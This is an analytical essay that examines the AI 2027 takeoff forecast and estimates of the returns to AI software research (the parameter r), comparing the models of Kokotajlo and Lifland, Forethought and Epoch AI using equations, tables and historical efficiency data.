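The published medians for the three gaps add up to nine months, but the median takeoff lasts 13 months because one slow gap is enough to make the whole takeoff slow.

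The same takeoff lasts nine months in the story's racing ending, in which the leading company does not slow down. Kokotajlo and Lifland were uncertain enough that they found the story's dates nearly as plausible as their median estimates.

The intervals describe the AI 2027 forecast better than its median of about a year. AI 2027 gave roughly a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow the superhuman coder within three months, and another 10 per cent that it would not arrive this century without more compute. Slow runs of the simulation are often slow throughout, because the first gap has a correlation of 0.8 with the step used to calculate the second, and the third gap builds on the second.

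Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch about the first two gaps. Four of them gave a combined median of 0.55 years for the first gap, with a range from zero to 2.1, which moved the arrival of the superhuman researcher to October 2027. Three of them estimated the second gap, assuming the superhuman researcher arrived in 2027, and gave a median of one year with a range of 0.1 to 2.1. Both medians were longer than AI 2027's. In the slow cases, the forecasters expected a longer first gap than AI 2027 did but a much shorter second gap.

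The FutureSearch forecasters thought the second gap contained less work than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, 11.5 human-only years against 19. Dividing the forecasters' median for human-only time by their median for calendar time suggests they expected an average AI speed-up of about 12, compared with 64 in AI 2027. This rough comparison suggests that the disagreement was mostly about the multipliers.

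It also fits the objections in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay, 2025), which argues that AI research differs from chess or poetry because experiments can take weeks or months to produce results, and because researchers need a great deal of context about their organisation and the outside world. Kokotajlo and Lifland had allowed for such bottlenecks, but Schwarz and colleagues thought the allowance might be too small.

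Schwarz and colleagues had two further doubts, which are harder to express as multipliers. A company with fast-growing consumer revenue might not devote most of its resources to AI for internal use, and a longer process would give the American government more time to intervene.

FutureSearch also expects the takeoff to start much later. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), published in April, moved its median date for the superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031 but still described March 2027 as unlikely. Lifland told AXRP that he would expect a later start to go with a slower takeoff. If automating coding turns out to need more compute and better algorithms than expected, the later steps probably will too.

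Kokotajlo is less sure. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he suggested that if AI crossed the relevant threshold later, companies would have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

### The weakest inputs

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note to the forecast acknowledging that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement. They believe this is unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Kokotajlo chose some inputs and Lifland chose others, and they did not have time to estimate each one independently. The result is closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's, though both found the overall distributions plausible.

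In the AXRP interview, published in August 2026, Lifland called the human-only years the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone to estimate them. For the multipliers, he and Kokotajlo could at least ask researchers how much slower they would work with a tenth of their compute. Researchers have much less basis for judging how long the company would take to improve on a superhuman coder without using it. Kokotajlo based some of the estimates on his own ideas, and Lifland roughly extrapolated them to the later milestones.

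The first estimate matters most because the other two build on it. With the central inputs, the formula gives a takeoff of about ten months. If both the first gap and the step from median to superhuman researcher took humans twice as long, the takeoff would last about two years and eight months. If both took half as long, it would last four months. The case analysis is too imprecise to rule out either possibility.

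The third gap also has a conceptual problem. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AI may eventually make discoveries that human civilisation never could, just as humans have made discoveries that chimpanzees could not. The number of human-only years would then be infinite, and so would the multiplier. They were not sure how to handle this. If superintelligence requires any such discovery, humans alone could not reach it in 95 years or any other length of time, and the forecast for that gap depends on two invented numbers having the right ratio.

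The simulation also uses the same four multiplier values in every run, so the published date ranges, though already wide, leave out any uncertainty over the multipliers. One of the two methods that Kokotajlo and Lifland trusted for the superhuman researcher gave a multiplier of 26, with a 90 per cent interval of 8 to 139. If the later multipliers rise or fall in proportion, the central estimates of human-only years give a takeoff of about two years at a multiplier of 8 and about four months at 139.

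Better measurements may be hard to get. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, who worked at METR when he interviewed Lifland, said METR was struggling to measure how much AI speeds people up because nobody wanted to work without it for comparison.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's other main simplification is to hold training and experiment compute fixed, which makes takeoff look slower than it would be. Added chips would shorten the slowest takeoffs most, because a company would have years to install them and they could produce gains that software alone could not. Kokotajlo and Lifland's later, slower model includes compute growth, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives as the reason very fast and very slow takeoffs are both less likely in it.

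## Whether AI 2027 assumes accelerating returns

In AI 2027's takeoff calculation, ideas get harder to find, which helps explain why the time humans alone would need for each stage rises from 4 to 19 to 95 years. But AI's speed-up grows faster than the difficulty.

Neither the shrinking gaps between milestones nor the rising progress multiplier proves the second claim. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the milestones, and a more demanding definition of superintelligence could have made the last gap the longest. The multiplier can also rise without progress accelerating. If the total research ever done on AI software doubles while the multiplier rises by half, the next doubling takes twice as much work. AI does that work only one and a half times as fast, so the doubling takes a third longer. Progress accelerates only if the multiplier more than doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

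AI 2027's central figures pass this test. When the company has about 10 years of cumulative research and a multiplier of 5, that total grows at a rate of 50 per cent a year. When the company reaches the superhuman researcher, with 15 years of cumulative research and a multiplier of 25, the rate is about 170 per cent. It rises to about 740 per cent at the superintelligent researcher and 1,550 per cent at artificial superintelligence.

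### One equation for both forecasts

Forethought's growth equation tracks the level of software, while AI 2027 counts years of human work. To compare them, let H now be all the research behind the current software since the field began, in human-only years, rather than just the work within one gap.

Start with humans working alone. Their number and their compute stay fixed, so only the growing difficulty changes their pace, and Forethought's equation reduces to:

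dS/dH = c · S^(1−β)

In the solution, software S is proportional to H^(1/β), where H is cumulative research. At Davidson and Houlden's β of 0.25, each doubling of cumulative research produces four doublings of software.

Now let AI do the research. Its labour is proportional to S, and the pace of progress depends on labour raised to the power λα. Humans and AI working on the same software face the same difficulty, so the term S^(1−β) cancels when one compares their speeds. The progress multiplier m is then proportional to S^(λα). Combining the two results gives:

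m ∝ (H^(1/β))^(λα) = H^(λα/β) = H^r

A multiplier of m means that the company completes m human-only years of research in each calendar year. So:

dH/dt = m = k · H^r

This r is the same returns parameter as in Forethought's model. In these units, it is the number of times the multiplier doubles each time cumulative research, H, doubles. Doubling H makes the multiplier 2.3 times as large at r = 1.2 and 16 times as large at r = 4. Dividing both sides by H shows that the proportional growth rate of cumulative research is k · H^(r−1), which rises over time only if r is above 1.

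The equation no longer includes software, so nobody has to decide how many extra copies a smarter AI is worth. But r now depends on an estimate of all past research, which is hard to measure. The equation also applies only when AI does all the research, and a superhuman coder may not meet that condition because humans may still choose its experiments.

### The values of r in AI 2027

Between any two milestones, the equation gives an average value of r:

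r = ln(m₂/m₁) / ln(H₂/H₁)

AI 2027's central figures give these results:

| Step | Cumulative research, in human-only years | Progress multiplier | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the superhuman AI researcher | 10 to 15 | 5 to 25 | 4.0 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 15 to 34 | 25 to 250 | 2.8 |
| Superintelligent researcher to artificial superintelligence | 34 to 129 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.6 |

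The returns diminish along the way but stay above 1, so AI 2027's central case is a software intelligence explosion throughout.

Kokotajlo and Lifland openly assume accelerating returns in AI 2027. Their supplement gives a median r of 4 and explains that a value above 1 means accelerating progress. They estimated r from the step between the median and the superhuman researcher, where cumulative research rises from 10 years to 15, or about 0.6 doublings. Their survey of AI researchers suggested that the multiplier would grow about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives an r of about 4.

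They also tried 10 years for the same step. Cumulative research then doubles exactly once, so r is 2.3, close to the value of 2 that Davidson favoured in 2022. By 2025 he had lowered his value to 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred a higher value mainly because they put more weight on jumps to new capabilities, but they considered an r of 2 well within their uncertainty.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also defended the assumption against Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, who argued that r was probably near or below 1 after allowing for data and experiment compute. Erdil and Barnett thought that even if an explosion started, it would end before software became ten times more efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that these constraints mattered but expected r to remain "significantly above 1".

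The table's first row matches their value of 4 partly by luck. Its multipliers are for the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher, but its 10 years of research are for the AI that matches a median researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland expect slightly before the superhuman coder. If the row started at 11 years, so that it included the 4 human-only years of the first gap, its r would rise to about 5.

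However, the supplement's headline value doesn't describe the whole takeoff. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduced a replacement for the original forecast, puts the original model's r at 2.77 and 1.56 at different points, almost the same as the last two values in the table.

The first fall in r, from 4 to 2.8, comes mostly from using a different survey answer. For the step to the superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland used a fivefold gain from replacing median researchers with the best ones. To estimate the multiplier for the superintelligent researcher, they counted only research taste, where the surveyed gain was 3.25-fold. Two jumps of that size multiply the pace by about 10, giving the multiplier of 250. Two fivefold jumps would have given 625 and left r at 4.

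The second fall was deliberate, because Kokotajlo and Lifland expected returns to diminish as AI improved. They raised the size of the last gap from 1.25 jumps to 1.5, which increases the research it needs, and lowered the final multiplier from the roughly 4,400 that their method implied to 2,000. The supplement attributes the first adjustment to r "increasing", which is presumably a slip. Without these adjustments, r would have stayed at 2.8. The lower multiplier accounts for a little more than half of the fall, and the larger gap for most of the rest.

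All these values assume 10 years of past research, a figure Kokotajlo and Lifland call a quick estimate. If the true figure were 20 and the next step still took 5 years, that step would have an r of 7 instead of 4. The following gap would have an r of about 5, but the human-only years it needed would fall only from 19 to 14. An error in the estimate of past research can therefore change r much more than it changes the length of the takeoff, so AI 2027's calendar times are a more reliable guide to its forecast than its r.

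Within each gap, r also varies somewhat around its average. AI 2027 raises the multiplier by equal percentages for equal amounts of work, which is not quite what a constant r would do. Taken literally, its rule makes r climb from 0.7 to 2.8 over the last gap, so progress would briefly slow just after the superintelligent researcher arrived. Kokotajlo and Lifland never proposed such a pattern, and it has little effect on the timing. Joining the same milestones with constant-r curves shortens the time between superhuman researcher and superintelligence from 0.46 years to 0.38.

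More importantly, r is not above 1 in every run of the simulation. Kokotajlo and Lifland varied the human-only years widely but used the same multipliers each time. The multiplier always grows tenfold between the superhuman and the superintelligent researcher, so r falls below 1 whenever cumulative research grows more than tenfold between them. Their published ranges imply that this happens in about 12 per cent of runs.

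For the last gap, the corresponding share is about 35 per cent if the simulation draws the number of jumps independently of the earlier steps. AI 2027 therefore assumes accelerating returns in its central case, but gives substantial weight to their ending before superintelligence. This helps explain why the forecast's median is only about a year even though a tenth of its runs do not reach superintelligence this century.

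### Running the takeoff with other values of r

The shared equation makes it possible to change r and leave AI 2027's other central figures alone. The superhuman researcher is the natural starting point, because AI does all the research from then on. It has 15 years of cumulative research behind it and a multiplier of 25. If cumulative research grows by a factor x, the calendar time is:

t = (15/25) × (1 − x^(1−r)) / (r − 1)

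At r = 1, this becomes 0.6 × ln x. Reaching a multiplier of 2,000 takes an 80-fold increase, so x is 80^(1/r).

| Value of r | Calendar years to a multiplier of 2,000 | Human-only years completed by then | Calendar years to complete 114 human-only years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, constant | 6.0 | 3,600 | 1.6 |
| 1.0, constant | 2.6 | 1,200 | 1.3 |
| 1.2, constant | 1.6 | 560 | 1.0 |
| 4, constant | 0.19 | 30 | 0.20 |
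| AI 2027 (2.8, then 1.6) | 0.46 | 114 | 0.46 |

The second column fixes how good the AI has to become, measured by its multiplier. At Forethought's median r, reaching that level takes about 19 months instead of AI 2027's five and a half. Adding AI 2027's five months for the first gap gives a takeoff from superhuman coder to superintelligence of about two years, or about three if r is exactly 1.

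The last column instead fixes the amount of research at the 19 and 95 years of human-only work in AI 2027's forecast, so the value of r matters much less. Even at r = 0.8, the company finishes more than a century of human work in 19 months, because it starts 25 times faster than humans and speeds up from there.

AI 2027 defines superintelligence by ability, so the second column is closer to what it means by the term. If returns are lower, reaching the same ability takes more research, and Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated their human-only years on that principle. But their multiplier of 2,000 for superintelligence was a guess, so the comparison shows how sensitive the forecast is to r, not how long a takeoff would last at each value.

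At r = 4, the two columns nearly agree because the equation reaches infinity after 0.2 years. Moving the endpoint from a multiplier of 2,000 to almost any higher one would add only a few days. At r = 1.2, the equation takes three years to reach infinity, so the choice of endpoint matters a lot.

The comparison also fixes the starting speed at 25. Forethought's median speed-up for ASARA is 8, measured against the recent pace of progress, and ASARA is less capable than AI 2027's superhuman researcher. Starting at 8 would make every constant-r time in the last column about three times longer. At r = 1.2, the 114 human-only years would take a little over three years. Disagreement about the initial multiplier can therefore matter as much as disagreement about r.

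The table also omits any ceiling on software. Using Davidson and Houlden's median ceiling, with r starting at 1.2 and falling steadily, increases the time to reach a multiplier of 2,000 from about 1.6 years to 1.8. The difference is small because reaching that multiplier takes only about 21 of the 88 software doublings between the starting point and the ceiling.

### The error in the timelines model

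Critics could reasonably say that AI 2027's timelines forecast left out diminishing returns, but that forecast is separate from the takeoff forecast. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the first superhuman coder would arrive. One version of their model extended METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. The other started from a benchmark of AI research tasks and added up the months needed to gain the remaining skills at 2024's rate of progress.

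In both versions, AI sped up its own development before it became a superhuman coder, but the calculation of this effect was wrong. If AI doubled the speed of software research, the model doubled the rate of software progress. But the multiplier compares AI with humans working on the same software, and the remaining problems are harder by the time AI provides that speed-up.

Suppose a fixed team has done 10 years of research. Another year adds 10 per cent to the total. Once the total reaches 20 years, another year adds only 5 per cent. If AI then doubles the team's speed, a year adds 10 per cent again, so software improves only as fast as it did at the 10-year mark, when humans worked alone. In the timelines model, this would have counted as progress at twice the original rate.

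Research teams have grown, and in the trend that Lifland and Jurkovic extended, larger workforces helped to offset the rising difficulty of research. Faster research reaches the harder problems sooner without making the workforce grow faster. In a semi-endogenous model, an AI that permanently doubled the speed of research, and never improved beyond that, would therefore boost software progress only temporarily. The growth rate would then drift back towards its old level. The AI Futures Project later acknowledged that its timelines model had made the boost permanent, an assumption the team had not realised it was making.

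Lifland had already made a correction in May 2025, a month after publication, by assuming that each doubling of total research effort produces the same amount of progress. This made the median date for the superhuman coder 13 months later in the version based on task length and 8 months later in the other. In both versions it was the largest of several changes, which together moved the first median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the second from December 2028 to March 2030.

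The takeoff supplement already contained that assumption in April. It can divide human-only years by the multiplier because both refer to the same stage of diminishing returns, as Lifland explained on AXRP. In the equation dH/dt = k · H^r, H already accounts for the increasing difficulty of research, because later improvements take more human-only years.

Repeating the timelines error in the takeoff calculation would have made a large difference. The step from median to superhuman researcher takes humans 5 years. Without diminishing returns, a gap twice as large would take them 10 years instead of 19, and the 1.5 further jumps to superintelligence would take 15 years instead of 95. At AI 2027's multipliers, the company would then get from superhuman researcher to superintelligence in about two months, compared with five and a half in the published figures. Diminishing returns therefore more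 than double the length of this part of the takeoff.

The estimate for the first gap is less reliable because Kokotajlo and Lifland accounted for diminishing returns there only by intuition. One of their reference points was the decade of progress from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, when AI researchers had growing teams and compute. The thought experiment allows neither to grow. If their intuition did not fully correct for this difference, the human-only years are too low, and the same kind of mistake could have entered the takeoff forecast through its inputs. The error would also carry over to the later gaps.

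Lifland and Jurkovic found a separate bug in the timelines code, which overstated how much AI speeds up research early on. In their example, the multiplier on research speed rises from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway there, the code gave a multiplier of 3.06 when they had intended 1.87. The bug brought the median forward by about nine months. The intended rule applies percentage growth only to the part of the multiplier above 1, which makes a large difference when the multiplier starts at 1.1. It would hardly change the takeoff, where the halfway point between multipliers of 5 and 25 is 11.2 under the code's rule and 10.8 under the intended one.

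Both mistakes weaken the case for a takeoff starting as early as March 2027. They don't directly affect the length of the takeoff, because the takeoff forecast takes the superhuman coder's arrival in that month as given.

### Where AI 2027 falls in Forethought's range

Forethought's model gives a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median. That figure compares the forecasts' results, and comparing r alone would have made them look further apart. Davidson and Houlden draw r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which excludes AI 2027's headline value of 4 but includes the values AI 2027 implies after the superhuman researcher arrives. About 11 per cent of their draws are above 2.8, and about 38 per cent are above 1.6. A run can also be fast with a lower r if ASARA provides a large initial speed-up.

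Such a comparison requires converting Forethought's years of AI progress into AI 2027's milestones. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Davidson and Houlden cite, offers a rough conversion. He estimates that a millionfold increase in effective compute, or about six years of progress at recent rates, might allow a company to run 1,000 times as many AIs, each four times as fast and considerably more capable.

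Davidson and Houlden apply this to a company that starts with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts. The company would end up with 30 million AI researchers, each ahead of the best human by about three times the gap between the best and the median expert. AI 2027's superintelligent researcher needs to be ahead by only twice the gap, but AI 2027 measures the gap from the median researcher at a leading AI company, who is probably better than the median expert. By this conversion, six years of progress would probably take a company past AI 2027's superintelligent researcher, but not necessarily to superintelligence in every field.

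## Estimating r from past efficiency gains

AI 2027's values of r are based on guesses about future research, whereas Forethought's starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. Because 1.4 is not far above 1, it matters how Epoch AI arrived at the estimate and how far off it could be.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, derive the usual estimator from Jones's growth equation. In the earlier notation, with I for the research input and θ for a constant, the equation is:

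(dS/dt) / S = θ · I^λ · S^(−β)

Suppose software and research input have both been growing at steady percentage rates, g_S and g_I. The left side is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. Growing input raises it at the rate λ · g_I, and growing difficulty lowers it at the rate β · g_S. The two cancel only if they are equal, which gives:

r = λ/β = g_S / g_I

The parameter r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. If the input is the number of researchers, and nothing else that matters has changed, this is the same r that determines whether automated research accelerates.

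In computer vision, the compute needed for a given result halved about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022, so efficiency doubled about 1.33 times a year. An r of 1.4 means that research input doubled 0.95 times a year, or about once every twelve and a half months. Over the decade, efficiency rose about 10,000-fold while the number of researchers rose 600- or 700-fold. r would have been 1 if the number of researchers had also doubled every 9 months, and 2.7 if it had doubled every two years.

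People use this estimator because it needs only two growth rates. But it assumes that both rates have stabilized, which can take decades.

### Chess, where the data are best

The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, have kept unusually good records. They estimate how many Elo points, the standard measure of playing strength, each improvement adds. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into computing time, treating about 99 points as equivalent to a doubling of compute. This gave them 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. They measured research input by the number of tests the project ran each day to check proposed changes.

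Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, so the simple ratio gives an r of 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the growth equation to the full history, they got an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The simple method overestimated r by a factor of almost three and put it above 1 instead of below it.

The two answers differ because Stockfish's early progress was faster than its research input could sustain. At an r of 0.83, tests growing by 23 per cent a year would eventually support efficiency growth of only 19 per cent a year, about a third of what the developers achieved. The fitted exponents also imply that once growth is close to its long-run rate, the remaining gap takes nearly eight years to halve, and the record is only eleven years long. Dividing the two averages therefore treats the early gains as if they were permanent.

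The fit has its own weaknesses. Efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers started using a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues chose a statistical model that allows for occasional jumps, but one jump is little evidence of how often to expect another. The input is also a problem, because the number of experiments depends on computing power as well as people, so the estimate doesn't reflect only the return to researchers' thinking.

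### Four fields with one data point each

For the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of efficiency growth. They counted research input as the number of different authors publishing on the subject, according to OpenAlex, a database of academic papers. One growth rate can't determine three unknown parameters, so they used a Bayesian method. They began with a broad distribution for r, centred on 1 with a 90 per cent range of 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it using the observed growth rate.

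| Field | Years | Efficiency doubled every | Research input doubled every | Simple ratio | Estimate of r (90 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 15 months | 3 years | 2.4 | 0.83 (0.58 to 1.07) |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
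| Logic (SAT) solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

The interval for chess follows from the standard error, and the growth of research input in the other four rows follows from the published ratios.

The figures for these fields measure different things. The vision figure measures the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much practice a system needs to learn by trial and error. The linear programming figure is the speed at which a program finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. The condition for an explosion concerns how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips, which isn't quite the same as training compute or practice time.

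The highest estimate of r, 3.5 for SAT solvers, has the weakest support. SAT solvers search for values that make a logical formula true. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes the experiment used as evidence of their progress, in which researchers ran 2019 solvers on 1999 hardware and early-2000s solvers on 2019 hardware. Each combination solved a similar number of problems, so software had contributed about as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues converted this result into a doubling time for software by using the two-year doubling time from Moore's Law. The estimate therefore depends on a rule of thumb about chips and on a count of authors that grew by less than 10 per cent a year.

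Eth and Davidson also made a rougher comparison for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent, which suggests an r of 4. They warn readers to treat this estimate with particular caution. One reason to agree is that close to half of the classes hardly improved. The median is only just outside that group, so a slightly different selection of algorithms could have produced an r near zero.

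### How far from 1

Only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1. Interpolating between the published percentiles gives a probability of roughly 85 per cent that r is above 1 in computer vision, a little under 80 per cent in reinforcement learning and 55 per cent in linear programming. For chess, the probability is about 12 per cent, assuming normally distributed errors.

The vision interval alone includes both slowing and accelerating progress. With Davidson and Houlden's value of 0.3 for p and a constant r, progress after 20 doublings of software would have slowed to 40 per cent of its initial pace at the bottom of the interval. It would be three and a half times faster than at the start at the median, and more than eleven times faster at the top.

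Epoch AI and Forethought draw different conclusions from the same table. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives most weight to chess, which it considers to have the best data. It finds it very plausible that r is above 1 in software but doesn't consider the evidence strong. Davidson and Houlden call the computer-vision estimate the best-quality data available and build on it. Eth and Davidson had argued that vision is closer to modern AI than chess or logic solvers are.

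Both choices are defensible. An image-recognition network has far more in common with a language model than Stockfish does. But the vision estimate comes from a single growth rate, and that method was badly off in the one field where the researchers could check it against a full history. If computer vision was also going through a burst of early gains in 2012, as a young field might, its r would be lower than 1.4, and there would be no way to tell from the data.

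*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the same estimates. It takes 1.25 as a typical return for software and allows about an order of magnitude of uncertainty in the parameter for rising difficulty. If that means a tenfold range centred on the default, r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 4, almost the same range as Davidson and Houlden's.

### The same calculation for language models

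Image recognition is a proxy for the systems people expect to automate research, which are built on language models. Measured progress in language models is faster, but estimates so far vary widely.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a paper from Epoch AI, estimates that training efficiency doubled every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency nearly triples each year. This period predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

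Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) puts the gain at a factor of about 6 a year, with a range of 1 to 50. In the same month, the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimated a factor of 16 to 60 a year for catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match something an earlier model could do.

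Estimating r from any of these also requires the growth of research input over the same years. Counts of authors are easy to get, but most people who publish on language models have never worked on a leading one. Research labour at the companies that build the leading models is a better measure, since ASARA would replace the researchers there. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a proxy of this kind, with labour growing at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year, or about 2.3-fold a year. This is somewhat faster than the doubling in computer vision.

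| Efficiency gain per year | r if research input doubles each year | r if it grows 2.3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times (1.8 to 5.3), 2012–2023 | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.4) | 1.2 (0.7 to 2.0) |
| 6 times (1 to 50), Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.6 (0 to 5.6) | 2.1 (0 to 4.6) |
| 16 to 60 times, MIRI, catch-up only | 4.0 to 5.9 | 3.3 to 4.8 |

The older figure gives about the same r as computer vision. The newer central estimate raises r by 70 per cent, and the catch-up figures would support even AI 2027's headline value of 4. But the range from Ho and colleagues includes no progress at all, which would make r zero. Uncertainty about how fast language models have improved now affects r by more than the difference between the two forecasts' values.

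The catch-up row probably overstates the r that matters here. A company that copies an existing capability knows it can be done, and may be able to learn from published methods or train on the older model's answers. AI systems pushing beyond the best existing model wouldn't have that help. An estimate that uses the faster recent rate of efficiency gains should also use the recent growth in research input. If the companies had been tripling their research effort each year while efficiency rose sixfold, r would be 1.6, not 2.6.

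Measurements of running costs are no easier to use. Eth and Davidson cite an informal analysis in which the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance halved every 3.6 months from late 2021. If research input doubled every year, r would be 3.3. But prices also fell because chips got cheaper and sellers cut their margins. Forethought's compromise estimate of a 6-month halving time gives an r of 2 on the same assumption about research input.

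Estimates of r based on short records can be absurdly high. OpenAI found that training efficiency for systems that play the video game Dota doubled every 25 days. If research input had doubled once a year, r would have been nearly 15. A new project can improve that fast for a while because its first version is far from the best its builders could do.

### Researchers or compute

The estimator gives researchers all the credit for gains that growing compute may have helped to produce. Forethought's growth equation, in which labour has weight α and experiment compute has weight 1−α, shows how much this could matter. If software, labour and compute all grow steadily:

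g_S = (λ/β) · (α · g_L + (1−α) · g_C)

Since r with compute fixed is λα/β, rearranging gives:

r = α · g_S / (α · g_L + (1−α) · g_C)

When α is 1, this reduces to the simple ratio. At any lower value, part of the credit goes to compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses growth rates of 1.1 for software, 0.85 for labour and 1.3 for compute. These rates give an r of 1.3 if labour gets all the credit, 0.5 if labour and compute have equal weight, and 0.3 if compute has a weight of two-thirds. Whether r is above or below 1 therefore depends on a weight that the observations don't determine.

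For computer vision, equal weights would cut r from 1.45 to about 0.7 if compute had grown only as fast as the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden also use equal weights in their simulation, but they lower their estimate by only a quarter to account for growing compute. They have reasons for thinking the extra compute mattered less than equal weights imply, but their equation taken at face value would give a much larger reduction.

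More data of the same kind wouldn't show how to weight researchers against compute, because when two inputs both grow steadily, almost any weighting fits the record about equally well. Separating their effects would require periods when a company hired many researchers without buying chips, or the reverse. The same article therefore proposes experiments, including randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much less they achieve with smaller ones.

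Compute can also complicate the estimate by changing which ideas work. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips could not have kept finding improvements that help only at larger scales. Past efficiency gains include many such improvements, but nobody knows how many.

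Two estimates for image recognition suggest how large the effect of scale might be. Epoch AI's 9-month doubling time is an average from a model fitted to many systems of different sizes. OpenAI held performance at one fixed level and found that the training compute needed to reach it fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, a doubling time of 16 months. With the same growth in researchers, the slower figure would make r 0.8 instead of 1.45. The estimates cover different periods, so scale doesn't explain the whole gap, but choosing between two reasonable measures of the same progress is enough to move r from above 1 to below it.

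### Who counts as a researcher

Errors in the research input matter just as much, and the input is harder to define. Erdil and colleagues counted authors whose papers OpenAlex classes under both computer vision and deep learning. Few people worked on both in 2012, so the count started low and grew very fast. Counting everyone in computer vision would probably have shown slower growth and given a higher r. If that broader group had grown by 30 per cent a year, for instance, r would have been about 3.5.

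Neither count is obviously correct, because the narrow one leaves out ideas that came from other fields and the broad one includes people who contributed nothing to the systems being measured. Erdil and colleagues would have liked to test which measure of input best explains progress, but they couldn't do so with only one data point per field.

A headcount also treats every researcher as equally good. If the people who joined computer vision after 2012 were less able than earlier researchers, so that average quality fell by 10 per cent a year, true research input grew more slowly than the headcount and r was about 1.7. If the boom attracted better people and average quality rose by 10 per cent a year, r was about 1.3. Neither error alone would bring r below 1, though either could combine with other errors.

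Headcounts also miss the work done by AI, and research at the leading companies now includes a good deal of it. Dividing recent software progress by the growth in human staff would therefore make r look too high. Tadepalli points out that the field has no agreed measure of how much AI research is automated, so there is no standard way to add the missing labour.

Progress may also attract researchers more than it results from their work, since people tend to join a field when it looks promising. Economists usually deal with this by finding a variable that affects progress only by changing the number of researchers. Erdil and colleagues looked for one but found none they trusted, and they warn that the resulting error could go in either direction.

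Even a long record may establish little, as the American economy shows. Productivity grew by 1.4 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014 while research effort grew by 5.2 per cent, which gives an r of roughly 0.27. The data cover every year, but the two series rise together so closely that, for telling λ and β apart, the 67 observations are worth about three independent ones. Erdil and colleagues could not statistically rule out that research effort, as measured, had no effect on productivity. They could rule this out for chess software, but their data for the other four kinds of software are too sparse for the test.

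### Whether r has stayed the same

A ten-year average could hide a steady decline in r. In computer vision, research input doubled about 9 times and efficiency about 13 times. Those totals fit a constant r of 1.45, but they also fit an r that fell steadily from 2 to 0.9. If AI had taken over the research in 2022, progress would have accelerated under the constant r but slowed from the first day under the falling one.

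Of these fields, only computer chess has enough measurements, from Stockfish, to look for a trend in r, but the fit to those measurements also assumed that r was constant. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls as software nears its ceiling, so they subtract 0.5 from it for the years up to 2030. The size of that reduction depends on their guess about the ceiling, which nobody can check against the efficiency data.

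Nobody has tested the growth equation at the speed of AI software progress, either. According to Chan and colleagues, economists have checked such models against growth of a few per cent a year. AI software has already been improving far faster than that, and it would improve faster still in an intelligence explosion.

### Evidence from 2026

The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite still come from training efficiency and from years of rapidly growing compute. They would prefer a measure that combines the costs of training and running a model, because a company doing automated research pays for both. No such measure exists yet, and research on reducing running costs could have quite different returns from research on training efficiency.

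*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) tests for acceleration differently, by splitting the feedback loop into three links: how much extra research improves algorithms, how much better algorithms raise AI's capabilities, and how much better capabilities raise research output. Each link is an elasticity (the percentage change in one quantity per 1% change in another) or a close equivalent. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three is greater than 1.

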